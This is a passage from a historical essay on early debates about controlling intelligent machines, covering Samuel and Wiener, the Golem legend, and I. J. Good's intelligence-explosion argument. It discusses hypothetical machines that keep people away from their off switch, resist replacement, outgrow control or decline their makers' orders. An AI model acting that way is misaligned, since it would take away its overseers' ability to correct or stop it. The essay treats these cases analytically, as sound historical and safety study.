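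In Gardner's sample tournament, the boxes learned to play perfectly after 36 games, 11 of which they lost. He urged readers not to analyse hexapawn beforehand, because it was more fun to learn alongside the machine. A reader who took this advice could build a perfect player without knowing how to play well. The builder put in the legal moves and a rule about beads, and the strategy came from the results of the games. Samuel could fairly have replied that the strategy still follows from the rules and the results, but in that sense a builder can "put in" a strategy without knowing what it will be.

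Gardner overstated the opposite view when he claimed that learning machines do what they have learned to do and not "what they have been told to do". He wrote that the programmer soon no longer knows what sort of circuit the machine contains. But Samuel's program regularly printed its twelve leading features and how often it had changed each one. If Samuel saw that the learning had gone wrong, he could restore an earlier state by hand. Likewise, the owner of the matchboxes can open them and count the beads.

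But someone who can read a program may still not understand it. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, imagined a sealed computer sorting cubes into two stacks. He thought observers would easily find approximate descriptions of the computer's rule but might never understand exactly how it decided. Giving them a copy of the program would not solve this, because its instructions look nothing like a rule about cubes and edges. Papert was discussing whether people's own judgements follow rules, and was not trying to alarm anyone about machines. But his example also supports Wiener's claim that designers can stop understanding how a machine reaches its conclusions.

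### Does the warning need a machine with a will?

Samuel had some reason to bring up genies, because Wiener's lecture included the genie that had vowed to kill its rescuer, along with the clever slave and Butler's conquering machines. Samuel's reply is strong against the idea of a machine that resents its owners, as Čapek's robots do, because he knew how a learning program worked from the inside and had found no resentment there.

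Samuel's argument does not help the owner of the bottle factory, because a machine that produces only what follows from its instructions will do the same with the wrong instructions. Wiener objected that the monkey's paw did exactly what the man asked. Samuel described the same literalness in machines but found it reassuring. The matchboxes have no will either, but an operator who misread the rules and removed beads after each win would be training them to lose.

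Samuel's explanation of why the program beat him also supports Wiener's worry that people cannot check a machine in time if it works much faster than they do. Samuel told Burck that the program used no knowledge that a person could not have. It won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years, so nobody could check its move by repeating the analysis before it played.

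Samuel's idea of subsidiary intentions also allows for a machine that resists being switched off without having a will. A machine that is switched off usually cannot finish its task. If a program could represent its own off switch and predict the effects of its actions, it might derive the subsidiary aim of keeping people away from the switch, just as the checkers program could derive a preference for the centre of the board. The checkers program could not derive an aim about its off switch because it represented only a checkerboard. Wiener had not described the danger this way.

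Samuel admitted one apparent exception to his rule. If people eventually built a machine as complex as the brain, he said, it would act independently of them. He told Burck that building one was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night, because nobody knew enough about how the brain is connected. Burck added an estimate by others that such a machine would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents for each brain cell and 1 cent for each connection.

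Burck's own figures give a far smaller sum. He put the number of cells at about 10 billion, which would cost $500 million. At his average of 100 connections per cell, the trillion connections would cost $10 billion. Even if every cell had 10,000 connections, the highest number he mentions, the total would be about $1 trillion, or a millionth of the printed estimate.

Samuel's better argument was that people would become more likely to build such a brain only as they came to understand thinking, and that this understanding would also give them more control over it. This assumes that people must understand an intelligent machine to build one. In his 1959 paper, he had described two approaches to machine learning. Researchers could train a randomly connected network with rewards and punishments, or design a program to learn only certain specific things. He chose the second approach because it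 already worked, and he joked in a footnote that the random networks were inferior to a flatworm's nervous system.

Yet he expected the networks to lead to general-purpose learning machines. At Cornell, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was already training one, the Perceptron, to recognise letters. Training a network this way requires knowing which answers are right, but not understanding how the network finds them. Today's language models come from this approach, so Samuel's promise that control would keep pace with understanding was least reliable for the machines that became most capable.

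### "Almost paranoid"

Samuel returned to the argument more than twenty years later. P. R. Masani, a mathematician who was editing Wiener's collected works, had sent him a paper from the early 1950s for comment. Samuel (1981) wrote his comments, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, on 3 March and revised them the next day. Both versions are drafts, and the second file also contains a letter to Masani and several passages that Samuel seems to have discarded.

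Samuel called Wiener's early paper level-headed and contrasted it with his later "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". In the early paper, Wiener had written that the dangers of machines were not those of an independent will, but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel told Masani that it was hard to disagree with Wiener so much and still write a satisfactory review.

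Samuel conceded that computers had far exceeded Wiener's expectations. They had become faster, cheaper and more reliable, and were mainly used to store and process information, which Wiener had thought they could not do. This was a problem for Samuel, whose own account was that Wiener had been calm in 1952 partly because he expected computers to remain far simpler than brains. If that expectation was wrong, one reason for calm was gone. In the revised draft, Samuel (1981) nevertheless added that Wiener's early conclusion was "still valid". In a discarded passage, he wrote instead that recent developments would have greatly increased Wiener's obsession if Wiener had foreseen them.

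Both drafts say that Wiener, who died in 1964, did not live to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". Samuel pointed to the good that computers had done. But most computers in 1981 ran fixed programs, so their record is weak evidence about machines that learn. And Wiener's sentence about people's stupidities in material form, which Samuel approved of, fairly describes the bottle factory.

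By this point the two men disagreed partly about who was to blame. In another discarded passage, Samuel accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, made a similar argument in a 1964 magazine article that ran beside *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with Wiener. Fano said that a computer may be a dangerous weapon in irresponsible hands, but so may a knife, and nobody would think of banning knives. The comparison works for a user who knows what the tool is about to do, but the bottle manufacturer did not know, and his machine kept working while he waited for the accounts.

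### Handing over the decisions

People can surrender decisions to a machine that has no will. Ulric Neisser, a psychologist whom Burck interviewed, even thought that the lack of human motives made a machine more dangerous. If machines thought as people do, he said, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. But a computer has a single aim and no feelings, and programmers can prepare it only for situations they have anticipated. Neisser thought these limits did not matter in technical work but mattered greatly in military, economic or moral decisions, where people expect a decision-maker to do the right thing even in situations no one foresaw.

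Burck gave the best reply of the period. He was answering David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who had warned in *Science* that a computer's neat, unhesitating judgements would tempt people to escape responsibility, much as Wiener's gadget worshipers did. Burck thought competition would prevent this in business, because smarter rivals would easily beat a company that left its decisions to a machine.

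That holds only while the machine's judgement is worse than the managers'. Once it is better, competition puts pressure on companies to stop making their own decisions. Cade described the same pressure among governments. Burck granted that if computers ever surpassed human brainpower, their judgement would be better too.

### Machines that could never be built

Other critics thought there was little to fear because intelligent machines were impossible, or at least very far off. Mortimer Taube, an American librarian who pioneered new indexing methods, made this case in *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* (1961). He argued that researchers working on machine translation and learning machines assumed without proof that formal rules could capture meaning and judgement.

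Samuel did not side with Taube. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he wrote that the subject was "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and "myth" may well be a reply to Taube's subtitle. He had been arguing with sceptics for years, and in 1959 he recommended checkers partly to demonstrate machine learning "to the unbelieving".

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, began a more famous dispute with a paper in December 1965. In an unfinished draft reply, Papert found three claims in Dreyfus's work: that there is some limit to what computers can achieve in principle, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit was not far beyond what programs could already do.

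Papert replied that a limit has no bearing on research until someone says where it is. He disagreed with Dreyfus that the field was stagnating and saw steady progress. He also complained that Dreyfus relied on early papers and on a child's 1960 victory over a chess program that its programmers were still debugging. While Dreyfus's paper was in press, a computer beat him at chess. Papert also objected that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a million times their capacity could do.

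Papert was right about chess. A computer earned the title of master in the United States in 1983, and another beat the world champion in 1997. But Dreyfus was right to doubt the timetable, since Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be champion within ten years.

Dreyfus also accused Wiener of exaggerating. Wiener had said that chess programs could match the textbook moves of a master game until some point in the middle game. Papert defended him by noting that Dreyfus had left out the next sentence, in which Wiener said that when the programs go wrong they "go very wrong and commit absurdities". Papert added that Wiener was contrasting weak chess programs with strong checkers programs, which Wiener said already played better than a master until the endgame. But Samuel had claimed only that his checkers program was better than average, and years later it still could not outplay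 the masters. So Wiener did exaggerate in the passage Papert used to defend him, but about checkers rather than chess.

If Taube or Dreyfus had been right, people would have had no reason to fear a machine that could outwit them. They would still have had to worry about the bottle factory, which needs no intelligence, and about officials who hand decisions to machines unfit to make them. Papert thought the philosophers' reassurance was itself dangerous. He sympathised with people who feared for society and its values, but wrote that "the steady encroachment of the computer must be faced", and that it was cowardice to rely on experts who promised it would stop.

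Paul Armer, who ran the computing department at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had a more practical complaint. In *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines* (1960), he argued that hostility to the idea of machine intelligence was holding back research. He asked sceptics only to tolerate the work, not to change their minds. He was mainly responding to people who denied that machines could think, rather than to people who feared losing control of them. His argument is a reason to continue the research, but it has no bearing on whether a machine will obey too literally, resist its operators or end up making their decisions. Wiener could have accepted Armer's point, since he had not asked anyone to stop building machines.

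## Why was the computer compared to the Golem?

Wiener put the Golem in the title of a book in 1964, and a year later Scholem named an Israeli computer after it. Both could expect their audiences to know the story in which a rabbi's clay servant gets out of control and the rabbi barely stops it. That story is much younger than the Golem, and the oldest Golem texts have little to do with control.

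### Golems without a purpose

The word "golem" comes from Psalm 139, where it means something like an embryo or an unfinished body. The earliest story, in the Talmud, does not use the word. A rabbi called Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to the man, gets no answer, concludes that a colleague made him and tells him to return to his dust. The story gives no reason why Rava made the man or why Zeira destroyed him. Sefaria's *The Golem* also reproduces the next lines, in which two rabbis study a "Book of Creation" every Sabbath eve and eat a calf that appears.

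In the Book of Creation (*Sefer Yetzirah*), God makes the world by combining the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet. Jewish mystics in the Rhineland put the idea into practice in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. According to the Jewish Museum Berlin, they shaped a figure from soil that nobody had worked and recited long tables of letter combinations over it. They expected the figure to get up if they kept to the right order. In a commentary from the period, quoted in the journal Sapir (2023), the makers walk in a circle and recite 221 alphabets.

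These mystics made a Golem to show their piety and command of secret learning, not to serve them. Moshe Idel, a historian of Jewish mysticism, examined dozens of such texts and found that hardly any put the Golem to practical use. Rubin (2013), in *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, adds that these Golems were almost never dangerous.

*Du Golem de Prague à celui de Rehovot* (Collet, 2008) retells one early text that does contain a warning. The prophet Jeremiah and his son make a man whose face bears the words "the Lord God is truth". With a knife, the man scrapes the first letter off *emet*, the Hebrew for "truth", leaving *met*, "dead", so the words now read "the Lord God is dead". He explains that people will see what Jeremiah and his son have made and decide that these two are the only God in the world. Jeremiah and his son destroy him by writing the alphabet backwards. This Golem,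 one of the very few that can speak, attacks nobody, and the danger he describes is that people will worship his makers.

### How the Golem became dangerous

A letter by the Christian German poet Christoph Arnold, printed in 1674, describes a Golem that does the housework and then escapes control. *The Golem* (Gelbin, 2021) recounts Arnold's claim that Jews made such servants after their festivals and brought them to life with an amulet bearing the word *emet*. The servant starts very small and grows a little every day. When it becomes stronger than the people it serves, they remove the first letter and it dies. A Polish rabbi named Elias let his Golem grow so tall that he could no longer easily reach the amulet, and when he tried to put it to rest, it fell and crushed him. In a version that Rabbi Jacob Emden told a few decades later, the Golem only slaps its maker.

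Jacob Grimm published Arnold's tale in 1808. From the 1830s, young Jewish writers in Prague gave the Golem a new maker, Rabbi Judah Loew, who had died in their city in 1609. Lüdicke points out in *Legendary Prague* that nobody had credited Loew with a golem in the two centuries after his death. The physician Leopold Weisel turned the Golem into a machine more than a century before Wiener did. In an 1846 collection of Prague tales, Weisel made Loew a skilled mechanic and the Golem an automaton that did its maker no harm.

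The Prague story owes much of its familiar form to a 1909 book by Yudl Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi. In it, Loew makes the Golem to protect the Jews of Prague from people who accuse them of ritual murder. Rosenberg claimed that Loew's son-in-law had written the stories and that the manuscript had been in a library in Metz for some three hundred years. Leiman (2002), in *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London*, identifies the book as a hoax that Rosenberg wrote himself. Chaim Bloch plagiarised Rosenberg's book in German, and translations of the two books spread the story across Europe and America.

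Rosenberg's Golem is obedient and takes his orders literally, and the book contains barely a hint of revolt. Rubin traces the rampages in later versions to Grimm, Paul Wegener's 1920 film and H. Leivick's play, published in 1921. The Golem that most people now know therefore combines Rosenberg's protector of the ghetto with the older tale's servant that grows too strong.

### What the tales imply about control

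The legend most resembles computing in its use of letters. *Sapir* describes the Book of Creation as the germ of "a kind of programmer's manual", and a mystic who recited the letters in the wrong order got nothing, much as a programmer does. But a program also determines what a computer will do, whereas in the Prague tale the letters only bring the Golem to life, and Rabbi Loew gives it orders separately. The letters are more like a power supply than a program, since Loew can stop the Golem by removing them but cannot make it behave better by rewriting them.

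The Golem obeys literally, like the monkey's paw and the sorcerer's broom, and its story may be connected to the broom's. In the 1840s Jewish authors suggested that Goethe had based *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* on the Golem. Gelbin thinks that later storytellers modelled their Golems on Goethe's poem, whether or not Goethe had drawn on the Golem.

Most Golems are mute, which the rabbis took as a sign that they had no soul or no intelligence. Muteness also makes a Golem harder to supervise, because it cannot ask what an order means or report that it has finished the job and is about to start on something else.

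The tales differ most over switching the Golem off. In the Prague version, Loew takes the Name of God out of the Golem's mouth every Friday so that it rests on the Sabbath. One Friday he forgets, and the Golem grows and rages through the ghetto. People fetch Loew from his prayers, and he tears out the Name and turns the Golem back into clay. The off switch works, and Loew hears of the danger in time because people can see the Golem in the street. This ending is therefore more comforting than Wiener's argument against off switches, which concerned dangers that nobody notices. Rubin observes that modern readers often take the story to mean that technology is threatening but controllable.

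Arnold's tale is less reassuring. Elias also knows how to stop his Golem, and he can see the danger because the Golem grows a little every day. But he keeps using it until he can no longer switch it off safely. His story can be used to argue for acting while the machine is still small, whereas the Prague story supports careful routines.

### Two mentions in Wiener's book

*God and Golem, Inc.* mentions the Golem only twice outside its title. Halfway through, Wiener remarks that two hundred years earlier the Inquisition would have condemned a scholar who claimed to make machines that learn or reproduce. The scholar's only hope would have been a powerful patron, such as Rabbi Loew found in the Emperor Rudolf. Wiener adds that a modern inventor need only convince a computer company, and can then "cast black spells from now till doomsday" at no personal risk. On the last page he calls the machine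 "the modern counterpart of the Golem" and says that his title takes no more than an author's normal liberty. He does not mention the Golem's growth, its rampage or the removal of the Name.

The remark about Loew leads into a discussion of sorcery, which Wiener defined as the use of great powers for base purposes. He compared it to simony, the sale of church offices, and to the Black Mass, in which a sorcerer shares a priest's belief in the power of the consecrated bread but wants to use it for himself. He wanted to apply these old names to people who use automation only for profit, or to start a nuclear war. So where he mentions the Golem, his concern is who holds the power, as it was in his writings of 1950. He used other tales, including the monkey's paw, to argue that machines do what people ask and not what they mean.

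Wiener chose the title because he wanted to discuss God, man and the machine together, as makers of things in their own image. He distinguished a pictorial image, which looks like the original, as a statue does, from an operative image, which does what the original does, whatever it looks like. He argued that a machine can make an operative image of another machine, even one whose insides nobody can see.

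Wiener's method was to feed the same random electrical noise into the unknown machine and into a set of standard circuits. A device multiplies the machine's output by the output of one circuit and averages the result over time. Each standard circuit's output multiplied by itself averages 1, and multiplied by another standard circuit's output averages 0. Suppose the machine behaves like three parts of circuit A added to one part of circuit B. Multiplying its output by A's then gives an average of 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3, and doing the same with B gives 1. When the dials on a combination of the standard circuits are set to these averages, the combination behaves like the original machine, even if nobody understands how the original worked.

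By this distinction, the Golem is a good pictorial image of a person and a poor operative one, since it has a human body but cannot hold a conversation. Samuel's checkers program was the reverse, since it looked nothing like a person but did something people do. Wiener's comparison therefore fits the act of creating a machine better than it fits the machine itself.

### Golem Aleph

Scholem used the legend much more fully. In 1963 the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, completed a successor to WEIZAC, the country's first computer. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*, Scholem suggested the name Golem Aleph, or Golem No. 1, to Chaim Pekeris, who had led the work on WEIZAC. Pekeris agreed on condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain the choice. Scholem spoke on 17 June 1965, the date given by both the National Library and Collet. Lilla's *Ignorance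 and Bliss* places the speech in 1969.

The machine worked to nineteen decimal places and could plot ocean tides. JTA's *Weizmann Institute Constructs Electronic Computer of Great Speed* put its cost at $800,000. Pekeris already hoped for a "Super Golem" that could forecast the next day's weather.

Scholem told the story of the forgotten Sabbath and then compared the two Golems point by point.

| | Golem of Prague | Golem Aleph |
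|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | Twenty-two Hebrew letters | Two digits, 0 and 1 |
| Source of energy | The Name of God | Electricity |
| Appearance | A human form | No external beauty |
| Size | Grew when it raged | Expected to shrink as engineers improved it |
| Speech | None | None |
| Learning | Probably could not correct its mistakes | Could learn and improve itself in some ways |

The best of these comparisons is between letters and digits. Jewish mystics, known as kabbalists, and computer engineers both got endless variety by combining a few symbols. Two symbols can replace the 22 Hebrew letters, because five binary digits have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, enough to give each letter its own. Scholem joked that the old kabbalists would have welcomed this simplification of their system.

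The point about size is of limited help. Computers shrank, as Scholem expected, but they also became more powerful. A computer's size therefore doesn't warn its owners of its growing power, whereas in the tales everyone can see from a Golem's height how strong it has become.

Scholem congratulated the "modern Kabbalists" on the new Golem's ability to learn, which Wiener had given as a reason why designers cannot foresee what their machines will do. A Golem that never learns is predictable. If it rages whenever the rabbi forgets the Name, he can make sure to remember, but one that learns may cause a different kind of trouble next time.

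It is unclear how worried Scholem was. He complained that the institute had preferred applied mathematics and "its sinister possibilities" to the department of "Experimental Demonology and Magic" he had long proposed. Then he told the Golem and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world". He had spoken earlier in the speech of the Golem's "dangerous tendency to outgrow" control, in a passage included in the Washington Examiner's *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth*, but he did not suggest how a computer might do so.

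Gelbin reads the speech as mainly a celebration. In 1915 Scholem wrote a poem lamenting the sinister Golem of Gustav Meyrink's novel, and fifty years later he turned the figure into a symbol of Jewish technical achievement. The closing plea fits that reading if Scholem meant it as a somewhat uneasy joke. Later writers on AI tend to quote the plea but leave out the demonology.

Scholem also called Wiener and von Neumann the spiritual descendants of Rabbi Loew, and some scientists have claimed to be his actual descendants. The best-known version of this story comes from a footnote in *The Second Self* (1984) by Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to computers. A contributor to the academic mailing list Humanist quoted the footnote in 1990, in *Robots and Golems*. Turkle wrote that three MIT researchers, Gerald Sussman, Marvin Minsky and Joel Moses, "grew up with a family tradition"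 that they descended from Loew, and that Moses knew of other American scientists who believed the same of themselves. Collet adds the engineer Theodore von Kármán, who advised von Neumann on his studies.

This is an anecdote about what families told their children. Even if the descent is real, it explains little, because a man who died in 1609 may have a great many descendants by now, most of whom never worked on computers. Wiener's own family claimed a different ancestor, the medieval philosopher Maimonides, though his father had doubts about it.

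### Golems that can talk

The most careful use of the legend in the 1960s concerned whether Jewish law could regard a machine as human, not whether people could control it. Azriel Rosenfeld, an ordained rabbi and professor of computer science at the University of Maryland, raised the question in *Religion and the Robot* (Rosenfeld, 1966). He used "robot" to mean a machine that could pass Turing's test, so that a person conversing with it by teletype could never tell that it was not human. Rosenfeld expected such a machine to demand "civil rights, union hours, the right to vote", and perhaps to ask to convert to Judaism.

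He looked for the features that make someone human in Jewish law. Human form is not necessary, because a Prague rabbi had ruled that killing a severely deformed child was murder. Intelligence is not necessary either if the parents are human. That left the question of whether a being without human parents could ever count as human, for which the Golem was the precedent.

Around 1700 a rabbi known as the Chakham Tzevi asked whether a man like Rava's could be one of the ten needed for communal prayer. He answered no, because Zeira had destroyed Rava's man, which would have been forbidden if the man had been human. Later authorities agreed and looked for further reasons. Rosenfeld noticed that nearly all of them cited the Golem's lack of intelligence and none cited its lack of human parents. Emden, the Chakham Tzevi's son, compared it to a dog trained to run errands. Rosenfeld concluded that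 an intelligent Golem "might well have been regarded as human".

The argument depends on the rabbis' silence about a talking Golem, but they had little reason to settle its status because the Golem they were discussing was mute. Some commentators also thought that only God could give a creature speech. Another wrote only that Rava had received no help from above, which leaves open the possibility of a talking Golem. Rosenfeld suggested waiting to see what AI research would achieve.

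His conclusion implies, though he did not discuss it, that the intelligence that could make a machine hard to control would also give its owners a moral reason not to switch it off. Zeira could turn Rava's man back to dust because the man did not answer him. If the man had conversed with him, the same command might have been a killing.

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined a Golem that could talk far better than its makers. In *Golem XIV*, published in part in 1973 and in full in 1981, the American military builds a series of ever more intelligent computers to plan its wars. The name is an acronym that includes the words "ethically stabilized". The fourteenth machine loses interest in military strategy, which it finds trivial beside philosophy, and lectures on the shortcomings of humanity until it falls silent. It understands what the generals want and declines to do it, rather than misreading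 an order or going on a rampage, so it is closer to Wiener's clever slave than to the Golem of the Prague legend.

### One late tale among many

Rubin's essay largely criticizes *Golems Among Us* (2004), in which Rabbi Byron Sherwin treats the legend as a guide to technology. Sherwin took the twentieth-century Golem as the standard one and interpreted the older sources to match. Rubin grants that he was entitled to do this, but objects that such a Golem is not typical of "some 1,500 years of thinking" about artificial life. In most of that tradition, only the most pious could make a Golem, they did so for no practical purpose, and the result was always defective. A computer that an institute buys to calculate tides has almost nothing in common with that older Golem.

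It is also doubtful that the dangerous Golem reflects Jewish wisdom about machines, because hostile outsiders helped create it. Gelbin traces its outline to Christian authors, some of whom treated the Golem as evidence of Jewish sorcery. In 1812 the novelist Achim von Arnim, whose dining club excluded Jews, even those who had converted, portrayed both a female Golem and the Jew who made her as greedy and deceitful. Jewish writers in Prague and Warsaw reclaimed the figure and gave it better motives. People who cite the legend as an ancient warning are mostly citing stories from the last three and a half centuries, several of which were written about Jews rather than technology.

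The comparison is still useful, because a late story can illustrate a problem as well as an early one. Elias's Golem is a good illustration of the danger of waiting too long to use an off switch. But the legend cannot show that computers will behave this way, and it illustrates some ways of losing control better than others. The Golem's literal obedience matches Wiener's main worry. Its rampage is a weaker match for a machine resisting control, because it has no aim and the Golem does not try to stop Loew from removing the Name.

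The Golem legend contains almost nothing about surrendering decisions to machines, which Butler and Cade feared. Loew remains in charge of the ghetto and never asks the Golem for advice. In the version Apprich tells in *Introduction*, the rabbi puts the Golem to rest once the attacks on his community have ended, so he does not have to decide whether to stop a protector that people still need. Any government relying on machines for its defence would face that much harder choice.

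Sherwin's lesson from the legend was that wisdom lies in "knowing when to stop". He thought it was time to stop when creations threaten to harm their makers, run amok or become their masters. Rubin replied that wisdom should ideally include stopping well before some of those things happen. In the legend, the Golem was already taller than Rabbi Elias when he decided to stop it.

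## What did I. J. Good add with the ultraintelligent machine?

I. J. Good expected intelligent machines to build better machines, which the Golem never does, though it grows in several of the tales. Turing had already predicted that machines would surpass people, and von Neumann had argued that a machine can build one more capable than itself. Good added that designing machines takes intelligence, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would speed up the development of the machines that replace it.

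Good was the son of a Jewish watchmaker who had escaped the pogroms in Poland. During the Second World War he worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre. The two also discussed intelligent machines and automatic chess there, as the filmmaker James Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good was a Bayesian statistician, meaning he treated a probability as a degree of belief to revise as evidence comes in. His papers on machine intelligence are full of odds, prices and dates, most of which he admitted were guesses.

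### A critical size

In December 1958, a year before Wiener lectured in Chicago, Good gave a talk at an IBM laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. The published version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), is mostly about the Perceptron, Rosenblatt's trainable network. Good thought the approach reasonable, though he noted that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems about the network. He also remarked that engineers might be able to copy the brain's structure without understanding it, whereas Samuel later assumed they could not.

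On the last page, Good imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design an even better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. This could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

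He did not explain how to do this. Williamson's fictional machines had much the same aim, with terrible results. Good defined learning as using experience to improve a procedure for achieving a given aim, so learning would not correct a mistaken aim, just as it would not have in Samuel's program.

Good also thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a "critical size", and that the world would then pass very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He recommended more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. This was an early argument for doing AI research as a precaution. The argument works only if the research produces modest machines that people can learn from before it produces one of critical size. Good did not discuss whether the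 research might just make the critical machine arrive sooner.

He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that anyone managed it within a century. That gives a range of roughly 1972 to 1989.

### One machine for the United Nations

Good returned to the subject in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), a chapter of *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology he edited. He wrote that it was becoming less convincing to say that computers do only what people program them to do. A program had recently proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. It compared the triangle AOB with its own mirror image, BOA, and Good thought this proof was better than the ones its programmers would have found.

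Good suggested that the hardest part of building an intelligent machine might be reaching the level of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors had human form for only the last million or so. A machine with a baby's potential might cost many times as much as one at the lizard's level, but giving it the infant Newton's potential would add only a little to the cost. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

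Good expected such machines to give useful political and economic advice if they were properly "motivated". This advice would be needed to deal with problems the machines themselves created, since eliminating disease would cause overpopulation and the efficient robots they designed would cause unemployment. To the objection that a machine without pleasure or pain cannot have motives, he replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had them. He added that machines might be able to feel. The missile is a good answer to Samuel's earlier argument that machines have no will, because it endangers anyone in its path whether or not it has a will.

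Good wanted the world to eventually have only one ultraintelligent machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would hold a summit conference by satellite and decide to join together, which could lead to world government. He wrote "Oracles of the world unite!", so he may not have meant every detail seriously.

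In Good's plan, the machines themselves decide to merge, so the American and Russian governments would already have lost control of them by then. Good did not say how the United Nations would gain that control. A merger would also remove the only other mind able to check each machine's advice.

Good considered a selfish machine, but only because it might refuse to design a better one that would replace it. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by getting larger. That would produce the better machine, but it would also make a selfish machine more powerful without making it less selfish. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

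### The ultraintelligent machine

Good gave the idea its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which he based on talks from 1962 and 1963. The paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He expected such a machine to set off an "intelligence explosion" and be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

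Good gave little support for his opening claim. He wrote that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve problems created by "microbes and men". Barrat thinks Good meant dangers such as war and the nuclear arms race. But the claim holds only if the machine removes more danger than it adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a 20 per cent chance of destroying themselves without the machine. If the machine removed that danger but had a 30 per cent chance of destroying them itself, they would be safer without it. Building it early also conflicts with Good's wish in 1959 for a longer transition.

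An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning its value could be negative, because the machine might make the human race redundant. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, to build one.

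The uncertainty about whether success would do good or harm matters more than the project's cost. Suppose a project costing a millikeynes has one chance in a million of succeeding, and that a success has a 60 per cent chance of being worth a megakeynes and a 40 per cent chance of doing that much harm. On average, the project gains 0.2 keynes, or 200 times its cost. If the two percentages are swapped, it loses the same amount. A sponsor who knows the exact cost and chance of success therefore still cannot tell whether to fund it.

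Very little of the paper is about control, though. Only about four of its 58 pages are about ultraintelligent machines and their value. More than half are about memory and how groups of neurons might store it, following a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb. Good thought the main obstacle was getting a machine to recall things and handle meaning as people do. To show why meaning matters, he estimated that if people can express each idea in 100 ways, a machine that stores links between sentences needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 links for every link between two ideas.

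Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, to use language well and to learn through rewards and punishments, much as a child does. He was right about the general direction of AI, but not about the tiny radio transmitters he suggested for connecting the neurons. In the 1962 chapter, he had noted that people would tend to call a machine's decision a "judgement" when its designers did not fully understand the logic behind it. He expected training by reward to produce such judgements. He was therefore recommending a kind of machine that its makers would not fully understand, but he gave only half a sentence to the problem of controlling it.

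### Does better design lead to an explosion?

Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument that each generation of machines will create a more intelligent one. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design a better machine than people can. Since people designed the first machine, this means it can design one better than itself.
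4. The new machine is also a better designer, so the same thing happens again.
5. Machine intelligence therefore rises explosively and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 is not fully secure, because Good compared his machine with any one person, while large groups of people design machines, building on earlier work. A machine could outdo the cleverest engineer and still be a worse designer than the whole profession. Its owners could perhaps make up the difference by running many copies at once.

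The gap between steps 4 and 5 is bigger. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but a series of improvements can go on forever and still add up to only a small gain. Whether an explosion follows depends mainly on how much each improvement contributes to the next. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later analysed the explosion in terms of "cognitive reinvestment", the use of intelligence to produce more intelligence.

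A simple model, devised later and not by Good, shows the difference. In it, the first ultraintelligent machine has a score of 100 and designs a successor with a score of 120, a gain of 20. The table shows what happens if each later gain is half the previous one, equal to it, or 1.2 times as large.

| Generations of redesign | Each gain half the last | Each gain the same | Each gain 1.2 times the last |
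|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 130 | 140 | 144 |
| 3 | 135 | 160 | 173 |
| 5 | 138.75 | 200 | 249 |
| 10 | 139.96 | 300 | 619 |
| 20 | just under 140 | 500 | 3,834 |

If the first gain is g and each gain is r times the last, the total gain after n generations is g(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), for any r other than 1. When r is 0.5, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total gain approaches 20/(1 − 0.5) = 40, so the machines keep improving but never reach a score of 140. When r is 1.2, rⁿ grows without limit, and so does the score. Good's steps 1 to 4 hold in every column of the table, but his conclusion holds only if r is large enough.

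An explosion also has to be fast. Suppose r is 1.2 and the first redesign takes a year, but each later one takes one and a half times as long as the last. Ten generations then take about 113 years, which gives people plenty of time to notice. If each redesign instead takes half as long as the last, the whole unlimited series of redesigns fits into two years, even if the gains stay the same size. In reality, something like the time needed to build and test hardware would stop the series before then.

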